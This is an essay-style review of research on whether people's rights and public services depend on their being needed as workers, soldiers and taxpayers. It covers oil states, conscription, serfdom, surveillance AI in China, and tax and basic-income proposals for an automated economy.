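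Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid such problems by comparing countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, more resource income went with less democracy in 8 and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. There had been some sign of this in Ross's earlier data. When he compared countries with their own past, oil's effect was no longer statistically significant, though neither were the effects of most other factors.

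Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, objected that comparing oil states only with their own past cannot show what oil did. If oil states gain 10 points on a democracy scale of 0 to 100 while similar countries without oil gain 30, oil may have held them back even though they became more democratic. They also noted that hardly any country produced much oil before the 1940s, so most of the two centuries of data were of little use for measuring its effects.

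One study used Haber and Menaldo's data to count how often countries moved from dictatorship to democracy. It classified a country as an oil producer if the country produced oil worth more than $100 per person a year.

| Period | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, without much oil | Yearly chance, oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, about 31% of dictatorships without much oil would become democratic within ten years, compared with 15% of those with oil. Countries with more than $500 of oil per person had only a 0.74% chance of becoming democratic in any given year after 1980.

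Andersen and Ross think the change happened because governments began to keep more of the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Dictators who controlled that money could survive the wave of democratisation that followed.

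This explanation fits the timing, but Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Geography may also matter, since many of the new democracies were in Latin America and eastern Europe, and many oil states are in the Middle East. In Ross's original study, allowing for region cut the estimated effect of oil by about 40%. Within Latin America the pattern may be reversed. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries were on average more democratic than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

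Ross has since reviewed the wider research. His conclusions, summarised in Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, include that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Oil has a limited effect on democracy. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil income explains only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' democracy scores since the mid-1980s, or perhaps 4.5% among the dictatorships.

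Other studies they cite find that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on existing democracies. This is probably the most encouraging result in this research for people in today's democracies.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

How well a government looks after its people does not depend only on whether the country is democratic. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have both been dictatorships for as long as they have produced oil. Between 1995 and 2014, each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in rents from oil and other resources. Eibl and Hertog contrast what happened to children in the two countries.

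| | Deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman (child deaths) | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea (infant deaths) | 263 | 109 | 89 |

Oman's child death rate fell by 94% and Equatorial Guinea's by 59%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which became a major oil producer only in the 1990s, about 30 years after Oman. The two rows may also measure deaths at different ages. But in 2010, after well over a decade of oil wealth, Equatorial Guinea still had a higher child death rate than sub-Saharan Africa as a whole. Eibl and Hertog report that President Obiang's small circle controlled the oil money, while most people remained extremely poor.

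Oman started out much the same way. Its ruler in the 1960s, Sultan Said, was determined to stay out of debt and refused to spend the new oil money on his people. His 1968 budget allocated 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He also thought schools were dangerous, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

Rebels had begun fighting in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. By 1968 they were openly Marxist, wanted to overthrow the whole government, and used the country's poverty to win support. A second group then organised young people in the north and attacked the army there in 1970. The sultan's son Qaboos and his British backers feared a revolution, so they removed the sultan that July.

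Qaboos ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Pupil numbers rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. He also used force against the rebels, and defence and security still took 45% of a much larger budget in 1975. His forces had won by 1976, but Oman kept its public services after the threat had gone.

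Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers with oil can afford to be generous to their citizens, and have a reason to be when they face a threat from below. The threat has to come from an organised mass movement that wants to take over the central government. Other threats don't have the same effect, because a ruler can pay off rivals in the palace, and better schools will not satisfy a region that wants independence. Rulers without oil may face the same threat from a mass movement but find it harder to pay for both soldiers and schools.

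Eibl and Hertog tested this using data from countries around the world since 1950. For each country where such a movement appeared, they combined data from countries without one to estimate what would otherwise have happened. In oil-rich countries with such a movement, secondary school enrolment over the following 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than that estimate. Access to healthcare and education also became more equal. They found no consistent improvement in countries with little oil, or where the rebels wanted independence.

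The Omani case is persuasive because the archives contain British diplomats' private records of why Qaboos wanted development. The worldwide result is less certain because revolutionary movements do not appear at random. It also seems to apply mainly to left-wing movements, which are the most likely to demand that rulers share wealth. Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil states that face no revolutionary threat treat people worse than similar states without oil.

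This implies that people could get schools and clinics without being useful, but only if some of them were dangerous. That supports Carvalho's emphasis on elites' fear of unrest more than the idea that governments look after people because they need their work.

### Whether paying tax makes people demand more

According to one part of rentier state theory, people watch a government more closely when it spends their taxes. If this is right, a government that stopped taxing them would face less scrutiny, even if they could still vote.

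Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested this with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that has oil and gets most of its money from the central government. In an exercise, some paid a pretend tax to the district and heard how much of its revenue came from taxes. Others paid nothing and heard how much came from sources such as oil and central government grants. Paler then surveyed their attitudes and gave them the chance to send a political postcard.

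People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the government and more likely to act against the politicians in office. But when Paler gave people information about how the district spent its money, the other group cared just as much about misuse. This suggests that untaxed people may not look for evidence of waste but will still object if someone shows it to them.

According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, other researchers reanalysed Paler's data and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked. The reanalysis tested the calculations, but it does not show whether people elsewhere would behave the same way.

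Experiments in Ghana and Uganda suggest that governments might not neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. In *Taxation without Representation?*, by de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, about half of participants signed petitions and donated money to have government spending scrutinised. They were no more likely to do so when taxes funded the spending than when oil or foreign aid did. *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) suggests that people may barely notice taxes included in shop prices, and that they may feel all public money belongs to them, whatever its source.

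The second reason has some support. *Owning It*, by de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, reports further experiments in the two countries, in which people demanded more of the government when they felt more strongly that its money was theirs. *Accountability and taxation* did find that taxation itself increased people's demands, but the result depended on how fully the experiment imitated a tax.

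Real governments have also introduced taxes without giving people more say. Saudi Arabia brought in a 5% value added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, after the oil price collapsed, but the country still holds no national elections.

These results weaken the claim that people stop caring what a government does once they stop paying for it. If voters came to see AI profits as partly theirs, perhaps because AI systems learned from what people had written, they might watch that money as closely as they watch taxes. But signing a petition takes little effort, and none of these experiments shows that a government would give in. People who only feel they own the oil also can't put pressure on a government by withholding payment, as taxpayers can.

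### Norway had voters before it had oil

Norway is one of the rich countries where Ross saw no sign that oil had harmed democracy. It adopted a constitution in 1814, and its parliament won the power to remove governments in 1884. All men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913. By 1967, two years before its first big oil discovery, Norway also had a national insurance system covering the whole population. When the oil money arrived, voters, unions, courts and an established civil service could already influence how the government used it.

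Norway was also already fairly rich, which makes it hard to tell how much democracy helped. Botswana, by contrast, was very poor when it became independent in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. Ross lists it as the country most reliant on exports of minerals other than fuel, at 35% of its economy in 1995. Although one party won every election until 2024, Botswana has remained a democracy and has handled its wealth far better than most. Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names it alongside Norway as one of the successes that economists need to explain.

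Venezuela's history suggests that early democracy may not be enough to preserve checks on an oil-rich government. The country held competitive elections from 1958 and had a large oil industry throughout. After Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, he used high oil revenues to pay for popular social programmes while weakening the courts and other checks on his power. In 2017 his successor's government replaced an opposition-controlled parliament with an assembly of its own supporters.

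None of these cases is a democracy that no longer needs workers. Norwegians still pay income tax, social contributions and a 25% value added tax, and oil has never provided most of their jobs, so the government would lose a great deal if they stopped working. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large outside income, but not that democracy would survive if that income replaced nearly everyone's contribution.

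### How far the comparison applies to AI

Drago and Laine accept that oil states still need people to run them. In Oman, Sultan Said lost his throne partly because his government could not contain the rebels, and Qaboos needed soldiers, teachers and officials to contain them. If AI did those jobs, a ruler might no longer face the threat that led Qaboos to build schools.

To see how this could affect a ruler's choices, suppose the ruler cares only about money and would lose everything in a successful revolt. A welfare programme that costs 15 would make a revolt less likely to succeed.

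| Ruler's situation | Income | Chance of losing power, without and with welfare | Ruler expects to keep, without welfare | Ruler expects to keep, with welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor state | 30 | 30%, 5% | 21 | 14 |
| Oil state | 100 | 30%, 5% | 70 | 81 |
| Oil state with automated police | 100 | 5%, 1% | 95 | 84 |
| Much richer AI state with automated police | 1,000 | 5%, 1% | 950 | 975 |

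In the first two rows, which follow Eibl and Hertog's reasoning, welfare is worth its cost to the ruler with oil but not to the poor one. In the third row, automated police make the ruler safe enough to stop paying for welfare. In the last row, the ruler is so rich that it is worth spending 15 to reduce even a small risk.

An AI state could therefore be more generous than an oil state if it were much richer and its ruler still had something to fear. But if automated police cut the risk below 1.5%, even this ruler would save money by providing nothing. People would then depend on the ruler's goodwill, or on laws that someone else could enforce.

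The other contrast, that oil runs out while AI would keep improving, is slightly overstated. AI cannot run out as oil does, but chips wear out and competition could reduce profits.

Governments may find it harder to capture AI profits than oil profits. They could seize oil fields in the 1970s because the oil was under their own land. AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China, and they can move some of their profits and computers elsewhere. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil strengthened dictators only after governments controlled the money, private AI profits might strengthen companies more than rulers, at least until a government took over the companies.

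Ireland gives some idea of how a democracy behaves when it relies on a few foreign companies for revenue. It raised about 27% of its tax revenue from company profits in 2023, mostly from foreign-owned firms. In 2016 the European Commission ordered it to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland challenged the order in court, partly to stay attractive to investors, and lost in 2024. The government has continued to fund schools and hospitals, but most of its other revenue still comes from taxes on people's work and spending.

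Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. If foreign AI replaced their workers, these countries would resemble oil producers before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit. But the oil producers still needed their own farmers, teachers and soldiers. Without AI profits to tax, governments might want to support people but be unable to afford it.

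## Whether workers and soldiers gained rights because they were needed

Kulveit and colleagues rely on the claim that people gained schools, legal protection and the vote because rulers needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They credit this claim to the American sociologist Charles Tilly.

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argued that European rulers built up their states mainly to fight wars. They needed men, food, horses and money, but the people who held most of these were reluctant to give them up. When rulers took what they needed by force, people hid grain, fled conscription and revolted against taxes, so bargaining was often easier. Rulers gave towns charters, let parliaments approve taxes and opened courts to people with complaints. Over several centuries, these bargains produced much of what we now call citizenship. Even after a failed revolt, a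 king might hang the leaders but then collect the tax in a more limited and regular way.

Tilly did not think need always led to rights. The Dutch and Russian states both needed men and money for war, but Russian peasants ended up with fewer rights. Dutch governments had to bargain with merchants, who could move their money elsewhere. Russia had fewer merchants to tax, so the tsars gave nobles control over peasants in return for the nobles' service. Tilly also worried about newer states that got weapons and training from foreign powers, because their armies could grow strong without any bargain with the population. An army of machines could let any government build military strength without that bargain.

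### Mass armies

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) measured how many soldiers 13 great powers used in their wars between 1600 and 2000.

| Century | Average size of armed forces in war years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

The world wars account for most of the jump in the last row. Onorato and colleagues think railways made armies of that size possible. Earlier armies had to carry their food or take it from the land they crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, great powers' wartime forces were about two million larger on average. The researchers found no general increase in army size after 1789, although the French Revolution is often credited with creating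 the mass army.

Most of these countries began conscripting men of all classes only after railways arrived. Austria did so in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916, although Prussia had started in 1813. After 1970, the share of the population that great powers mobilised fell back to roughly its level before 1859. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to missiles and other accurate long-range weapons. Great powers fought few wars in those years, so the evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the rise. Still, the decline suggests that technology can reduce a government's need for soldiers as well as increase it.

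Mass armies may have given governments a reason to treat people better. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni, who argue that elites provided public services and took less for themselves so that people would accept fighting. For the same reason, elites also used indoctrination to try to make the population more alike and more loyal.

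Britain in 1918 is a good example of military service bringing the vote. Before the First World War, about 40% of British men could not vote. A law passed near the end of the war gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19. It also took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

But other countries conscripted men for decades without giving them much say in government. Russia had no elected national parliament until 1906, more than 30 years after it introduced general conscription. Until 1918, Prussia kept a voting system in which the votes of the rich counted for far more. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving as soldiers.

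The world wars also led to much higher taxes on the rich. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) explains such increases partly as a matter of fairness. Voters thought that if the state was forcing ordinary men to risk their lives, it should make the rich give up some of their money, especially when some rich people were profiting from the war.

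The evidence from countries that stopped needing mass armies is mixed. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and its top income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, though it had other reasons for cutting taxes. Many European countries have also ended conscription, and none took the vote away from men who no longer had to serve. This is encouraging, but governments still needed those men as workers and taxpayers.

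### Fear of revolution

Rulers may also have extended the vote because they feared revolution. That fear is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked at what European governments did after revolutions in other countries. A revolution abroad could encourage people at home to revolt and make their rulers fear that they might.

When Britain's prime minister, Lord Grey, presented his plan to extend the vote soon after the French revolution of 1830, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In March 1848, the king of Denmark promised reforms to a crowd outside his palace as revolutions spread across central Europe.

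Aidt and Jensen tested whether such cases were typical, using data from 1820 to 1938. In 12 western European countries, one more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major voting reform that year by 75%. If the chance of reform would otherwise have been 4%, it rose to 6.8%. The effect was larger in countries closer to the revolution. Revolutions also made reform more likely in a broader sample of up to 21 countries.

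Liberal ideas may have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen tried to allow for this by counting influential liberal writers from each country, and the effect of revolutions hardly changed. The number of writers had no clear effect. This is weak evidence against the importance of moral conviction, because a count of writers is a poor measure of how many people they persuaded.

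The same study also gives some support to the idea that governments extended the vote because they needed soldiers. Being at war was associated with an increase of 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. But Aidt and Jensen found no statistically significant effect of war on the timing of reforms.

The evidence on revolutions partly distinguishes whether people gained rights because they were dangerous or because they were useful, but soldiers were both. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers sent against the crowds refused to keep shooting and joined them. Germany's revolution in 1918 began with sailors who refused to put to sea. Rulers who needed mass armies had to arm large numbers of people who might turn against them.

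The reforms were often as small as rulers could make them. Many countries kept an unelected upper house that could block laws, or open ballots that let landlords see how their tenants voted. Rulers can also respond to a threat with repression instead of reform. In Aidt and Jensen's model, they choose repression if they would lose less by it than by sharing power.

Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports a similar link between the threat of revolution and democratic change in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007, so the pattern is not unique to Europe before the Second World War.

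### Schools that taught obedience

Research by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan suggests that when governments provided public schooling, they often wanted obedient subjects more than skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues, however, cite her when they present public schooling as a case of governments investing in people they need.

In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), Paglayan used data on 109 countries over 200 years and found that state-controlled primary schooling began, on average, almost a century before democracy. In three quarters of the countries, most people already had access to it when the country became democratic. Democracy therefore did little on average to increase primary enrolment, although it could raise it where most children were still out of school.

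Her next study, *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars. Chile's government did so after a rebellion in 1859, particularly in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan argues that mass violence convinced elites they needed to teach the poor to respect authority. Oman's Sultan Said, by contrast, thought that educated people would be harder to rule.

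The governments still needed people in a sense, because they wanted them to obey without constant force. But a government can need obedience from people whose work is worth nothing to it. If AI gave it a cheaper way to secure obedience, this reason for funding schools would weaken too.

Sultan Said's fear had some basis, because schools that a government builds to control people can also teach them to read, argue and organise. Kulveit and colleagues credit education and the rule of law with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

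### When being needed leads to coercion

The strongest evidence against a simple link between need and rights comes from places where workers were scarce. Scarcity makes workers more valuable, but it also gives employers more reason to stop them from leaving.

After the Black Death, English landlords tried to hold down pay through a law of 1351, which capped it at its level before the plague and required people without land to accept work. The law didn't work for long, because landlords competed for the same workers and tenants. Someone who ran away from one manor could often find land or better pay on another. By the middle of the fifteenth century, a building worker's wages bought roughly twice as much as before the plague. Serfdom, which had tied many peasants to their lord's land, had mostly disappeared by 1500, although Parliament never abolished it.

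Landlords in much of eastern Europe also wanted more workers, but serfdom spread there. Russian law let peasants leave their landlords only around St George's Day in late November, and the government later suspended even that right. A law code of 1649 let landlords reclaim runaways no matter how long ago they had left. Polish landlords gained similar powers and made peasants work the landlords' fields several days a week, often to grow grain for export.

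The historian Robert Brenner used this contrast in 1976 to argue that population alone could not explain what happened to peasants, and he put more weight on how well they could organise. Villages in western Germany had long run many of their own affairs and resisted their lords together, while villages further east were newer and had weaker institutions. The comparison between England and eastern Europe is imperfect because eastern serfdom tightened mainly in the two or three centuries after the Black Death, but it shows that landlords' need for workers could lead to opposite results.

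In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together. If a family can grow food worth 100 on free land, a landowner would have to pay it at least 100 and would keep nothing. If the government stops the family from leaving, the landowner can give it 40 and keep 60. Landowners therefore gain most from coercion when free workers would be in the best position to bargain.

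Domar recognised that this could not explain England, where serfdom declined even though land was plentiful after the plague. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky addressed the problem in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model, labour scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, so employers gain more by forcing them to work harder. But it can also raise what workers would earn elsewhere, which makes coercion less worthwhile.

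A hypothetical landlord's choice between free and forced workers shows how these effects compete. A free worker produces 8 sacks of grain, and the landlord must pay them the town wage. A forced worker produces 12 sacks and gets food worth 10 sacks. The landlord must also hire guards at twice the town wage, a cost that rises with the wage because better jobs in town give forced workers more reason to escape.

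| Situation | Price of a sack | Town wage | Profit with a free worker | Profit with a forced worker | What the worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers are plentiful | 5 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Workers are scarce, but town jobs pay no more | 10 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Workers are scarce and towns compete for them | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

The landlord chooses whichever arrangement earns more. Labor scarcity halves the worker's income if the worker has no better place to go, and doubles it if the worker does. The second row resembles Polish estates that sold grain abroad while nearby towns were weak, and the third row is closer to England.

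### Slavery and the American South

Slavery in the Americas is an extreme case of people being needed without having rights. Land was plentiful and workers were scarce. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships across the Atlantic. Planters depended on enslaved people to produce nearly everything they sold. Yet in parts of the Caribbean, planters found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep alive the people they already held.

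Almost four million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860. Slave owners knew how much they could lose if these people left or organised. Armed patrols hunted runaways, and several states banned teaching enslaved people to read. During the Civil War, hundreds of thousands escaped to Union lines, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. Their service strengthened the case for ending slavery and giving Black men the vote.

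Southern landowners still needed Black workers after the Civil War, but that did not protect Black people's right to vote once the federal government stopped enforcing it. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, after the state adopted new voting rules. Cotton farming depended heavily on Black labour throughout this period.

Some workers could escape by leaving, but their departure did not necessarily win better terms for those who stayed. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), the economists Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu studied the great Mississippi flood of 1927, after which many Black families left the flooded counties and did not return. Landowners there had resisted losing their cheap workforce, but afterward they invested more in machinery than landowners in similar counties nearby and came to need fewer workers.

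### Keeping order with fewer people

Coercion has usually needed many people too. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. That October, the security forces in Leipzig let a crowd of about 70,000 march rather than attack it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and that democracies can also use it for authoritarian purposes.

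The best evidence on whether such technology suppresses protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of local government purchases. After unrest, local police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI.

That makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because the places with the most AI often have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, since thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest locally when unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China. They estimated how much unrest the weather would normally produce, then checked whether it produced less where security agencies had already bought more AI.

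An increase of one standard deviation in the agencies' stock of AI, which is a large but not extreme difference, reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, so weather that would normally have led to eight extra incidents would have led to about six. The reduction was about twice as large where the agencies had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies.

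Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs to keep order.

The evidence has limits. The weather is close to random, but the agencies' decisions to buy AI were not, and the main estimate is fairly imprecise. Chinese news also leaves out some protests. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

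People still do much of the work of preventing unrest. SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* describes local agents who patrol neighbourhoods, settle complaints and lose points on their evaluations if they fail to prevent protests. Complaints were less likely to turn into unrest where there were more of these agents, who can promise to get people's problems fixed. Additional cameras had no such effect.

The agents may have less freedom than this suggests. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes work by Han Zhang, who points out that governments used to have little idea whether such agents were actually patrolling. Zhang calls the newer system a "two-layer panopticon" because the government can use technology to watch the agents as well as the public. A government might therefore be able to make its officials more obedient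 even before it can replace them.

Studies of surveillance in China have reached conflicting results. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, suggests that this is partly because researchers have not distinguished between different technologies. Visible cameras may make people careful about where they gather, while algorithms can help police identify organisers and intervene early. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance also makes people more obedient in daily life, but that this effect fades as they get used to being watched.

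Surveillance may affect how well a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020) argues that a ruler who cannot identify opponents has to keep the whole population fairly content, for example by providing public services. With surveillance, the ruler can identify opponents, arrest a few people and spend less on everyone else. Xu found that Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance arrested more political activists and spent more on public security, but provided fewer public services. This fits the earlier example of the oil ruler who stopped paying for welfare once automated police made revolt unlikely.

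China also sells these systems abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. Their political institutions tended to get worse around the same time, although this does not prove that the imports caused the decline.

### Needing people is not enough

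The evidence suggests that being needed helps people gain rights if they can also withhold their work, organise or leave. English tenants could move to another manor, and conscripts could refuse to fight. Need by itself did not produce rights. Serfs and enslaved people were among the most needed workers in history, and their masters used force because they needed them. People can also win concessions by threatening revolt, even if nobody needs their work, but they still have to organise.

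It could therefore matter a great deal whether AI replaces workers before or after it enables governments to prevent protest. If it replaces workers first, people would lose much of their economic leverage but could still resist. If governments can prevent protest while they still need workers, the closer precedent is serfdom. Facial recognition is already helping to suppress protests in China, where the economy still depends on hundreds of millions of workers.

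## Protections that could be set up now, and whether they would last

Workers can still strike and voters can still remove governments, so they are well placed to ask for protection against a time when strikes and protests achieve less. But whoever grants the protection may later be strong enough to withdraw it. This is a commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

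### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year. People can stop production by striking, so they receive 30 and the owners of capital keep 70. Automation would raise output to 300, but strikes would then do little damage and people could enforce a claim to only 5.

| | People get | Owners get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 30 | 70 | 100 |
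| Automation with a promise that owners can break | 5 | 295 | 300 |
| Automation with a binding deal | 60 | 240 | 300 |

The owners could sincerely offer 60, but once the machines were running, they would save 55 a year by breaking that promise. People who foresee this will block automation while they can, even though a binding deal would double their income and more than triple the owners'.

A deal can be worth accepting even if it might fail. People who care only about their average income should accept the offer of 60 if it has more than about a 45% chance of lasting. An offer of 150 would need only a 17% chance, but the owners would also gain more by breaking it. People who could not live on the 5 they would get if the deal failed should want much better odds.

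The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this problem in 2000 to explain why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century rather than promising the poor more money. Elites could cancel that promise once the threat of revolution had passed, but the vote gave people a continuing say over taxes and spending.

*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) builds on this argument and calls the welfare state a "commitment technology". Ova also estimates how long a threat of revolt lasts. People get used to a lower standard of living, so their willingness to take risks fades. If half of the shock wears off every two years, and the initial loss was eight times the smallest loss that would make people revolt, the threat lasts six years. Ova's estimates range from roughly four to nine years. They rely on studies of how quickly people's happiness recovers, which are a rough guide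 to politics, but they suggest that people who lost their work to AI might have only a few years to turn their anger into lasting laws.

Elites can take back the vote too. France gave the vote to nearly all men after the revolution of February 1848, and the electorate grew from about 250,000 to more than 9 million. The army crushed a workers' uprising in Paris that June. In May 1850, after the left had done well in by-elections, a conservative assembly required voters to have lived in the same place for three years. This took the vote from about 3 million men, many of them workers who moved to find jobs. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte restored their votes when he seized power in 1851, but his government then controlled elections so tightly that voting had little effect.

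Mohseni finds the same problem between people and AI. In a two-period version of the model, people can halt the development of more independent AI after the first period. They do so if they expect the next bargain to leave them worse off, even when some division of the gains would benefit both sides. If the AI could bind itself in advance, people would halt development only when no such division existed.

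Mohseni therefore recommends that, while people can still halt AI, they build ways to commit it to future terms. Those terms depend on who is stronger when they are agreed, and the arrangement must hold against an AI that may later be able to outthink the people enforcing it. An AI that cares about people only moderately may not solve the problem. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halt such an AI more often, because they already have a good deal and so have more to lose.

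### Taxing an economy with little wage income

Governments could try to secure people's share through taxes, but growth from AI will not necessarily make this easier. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model public finances in the European Union, where most governments tax work more heavily than capital. If a government taxes labour income at 40% and capital income at 20%, a fall of five percentage points in labour's share of national income lowers its revenue by 1% of national income.

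In the main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, yet government deficits grow by nearly one percentage point of value added because public services expand with demand. If governments held services at their current level, deficits would shrink by 1.5 points. Services could grow by 7.3% without increasing deficits, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. The outlook is worse if foreigners own the new machines, since much of the income then escapes local taxes.

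In this mild form of automation, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and everyone keeps a job. Bastani and colleagues also assume that pensions and other cash payments grow with the economy. Governments could offset the pressure by tying those payments to prices or wages instead, but people who live on them would then fall further behind.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have studied what governments could tax if wages became a small part of the economy. In their model, the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of GDP, is

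L / (1 + εL),

where L is the labour share and ε measures how much the taxable income from work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, the limit is 37.5% of GDP when the labour share is 60% but only about 9% when it is 10%. The average OECD government now raises about 17% of GDP from personal income tax and social contributions.

According to Growiec and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood see two stages. In the first, wages shrink but people still do most of the consuming. Governments can then rely on consumption taxes, which reach owners as well as workers and do less to discourage investment. In the second, AI systems use a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption, and governments have to tax capital directly. Suppose households spend 70 in an economy of 100. A 20% consumption tax raises 14, or 14% of output. If the economy grows to 1,000 but households spend only 100 and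 the rest goes into new machines, the same tax raises 20, or 2% of output.

### Token taxes and permits

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax, charged as a percentage of the customer's bill for using AI. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process and generate, and many AI companies charge by the token. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

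To stop companies from under-reporting, the firm that runs the computers would check their token counts without inspecting the model. If that failed, it would apply an average rate for that kind of model, and then inspect the model directly if necessary. These checks would be much harder to carry out on a company that ran a downloadable model on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues leave that problem for further research.

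A larger gap is that the tax would apply only to final customers. A bank that replaced 1,000 clerks with AI would owe nothing because it is a business customer, while a student using a chatbot would pay. Taxing businesses too would bring in more money, but it would raise the cost of AI that helps workers.

Growiec and colleagues expect the token tax to lose its effect as AI software becomes plentiful and most income goes to the owners of computers and robots. That seems too pessimistic if the tax applies to the whole price of a token, because that price includes the cost of computing.

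Foreign pressure may be a more immediate threat. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax on large digital companies. Canada then dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due.

Permits could be harder to avoid. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Larsen and colleagues in which countries would cap the production of computing and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would have to pay before they built anything, so they would have fewer ways to hide their profits later. The countries would still have to agree on the cap and keep to it.

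Taxes on land and electricity have a similar advantage, since companies cannot move land abroad and governments already meter electricity. All of these taxes strengthen governments without giving people anything new to withhold, so people still depend on governments choosing to spend the money on them.

### Basic income and shared capital

A universal basic income would give everyone the same regular payment without conditions. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found improvements in well-being and small effects on how much people work, but no country has introduced one permanently.

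A payment that rose only with prices would soon become small relative to a fast-growing economy. If the economy grew 10% a year, a $12,000 payment that grew at the same rate would reach about $81,000 after 20 years. If the payment rose only with inflation of 2% a year, it would reach about $18,000. Growiec and colleagues propose tying the payment to income from capital. They expect capital owners to lobby against this, because each year's increase would come out of their returns.

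Universal basic capital would instead give everyone a right to a share of capital income, which would grow with the capital. In one version, large companies would transfer part of their shares to a public fund that everyone owned equally. Each company's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so moving its headquarters abroad would not reduce the contribution.

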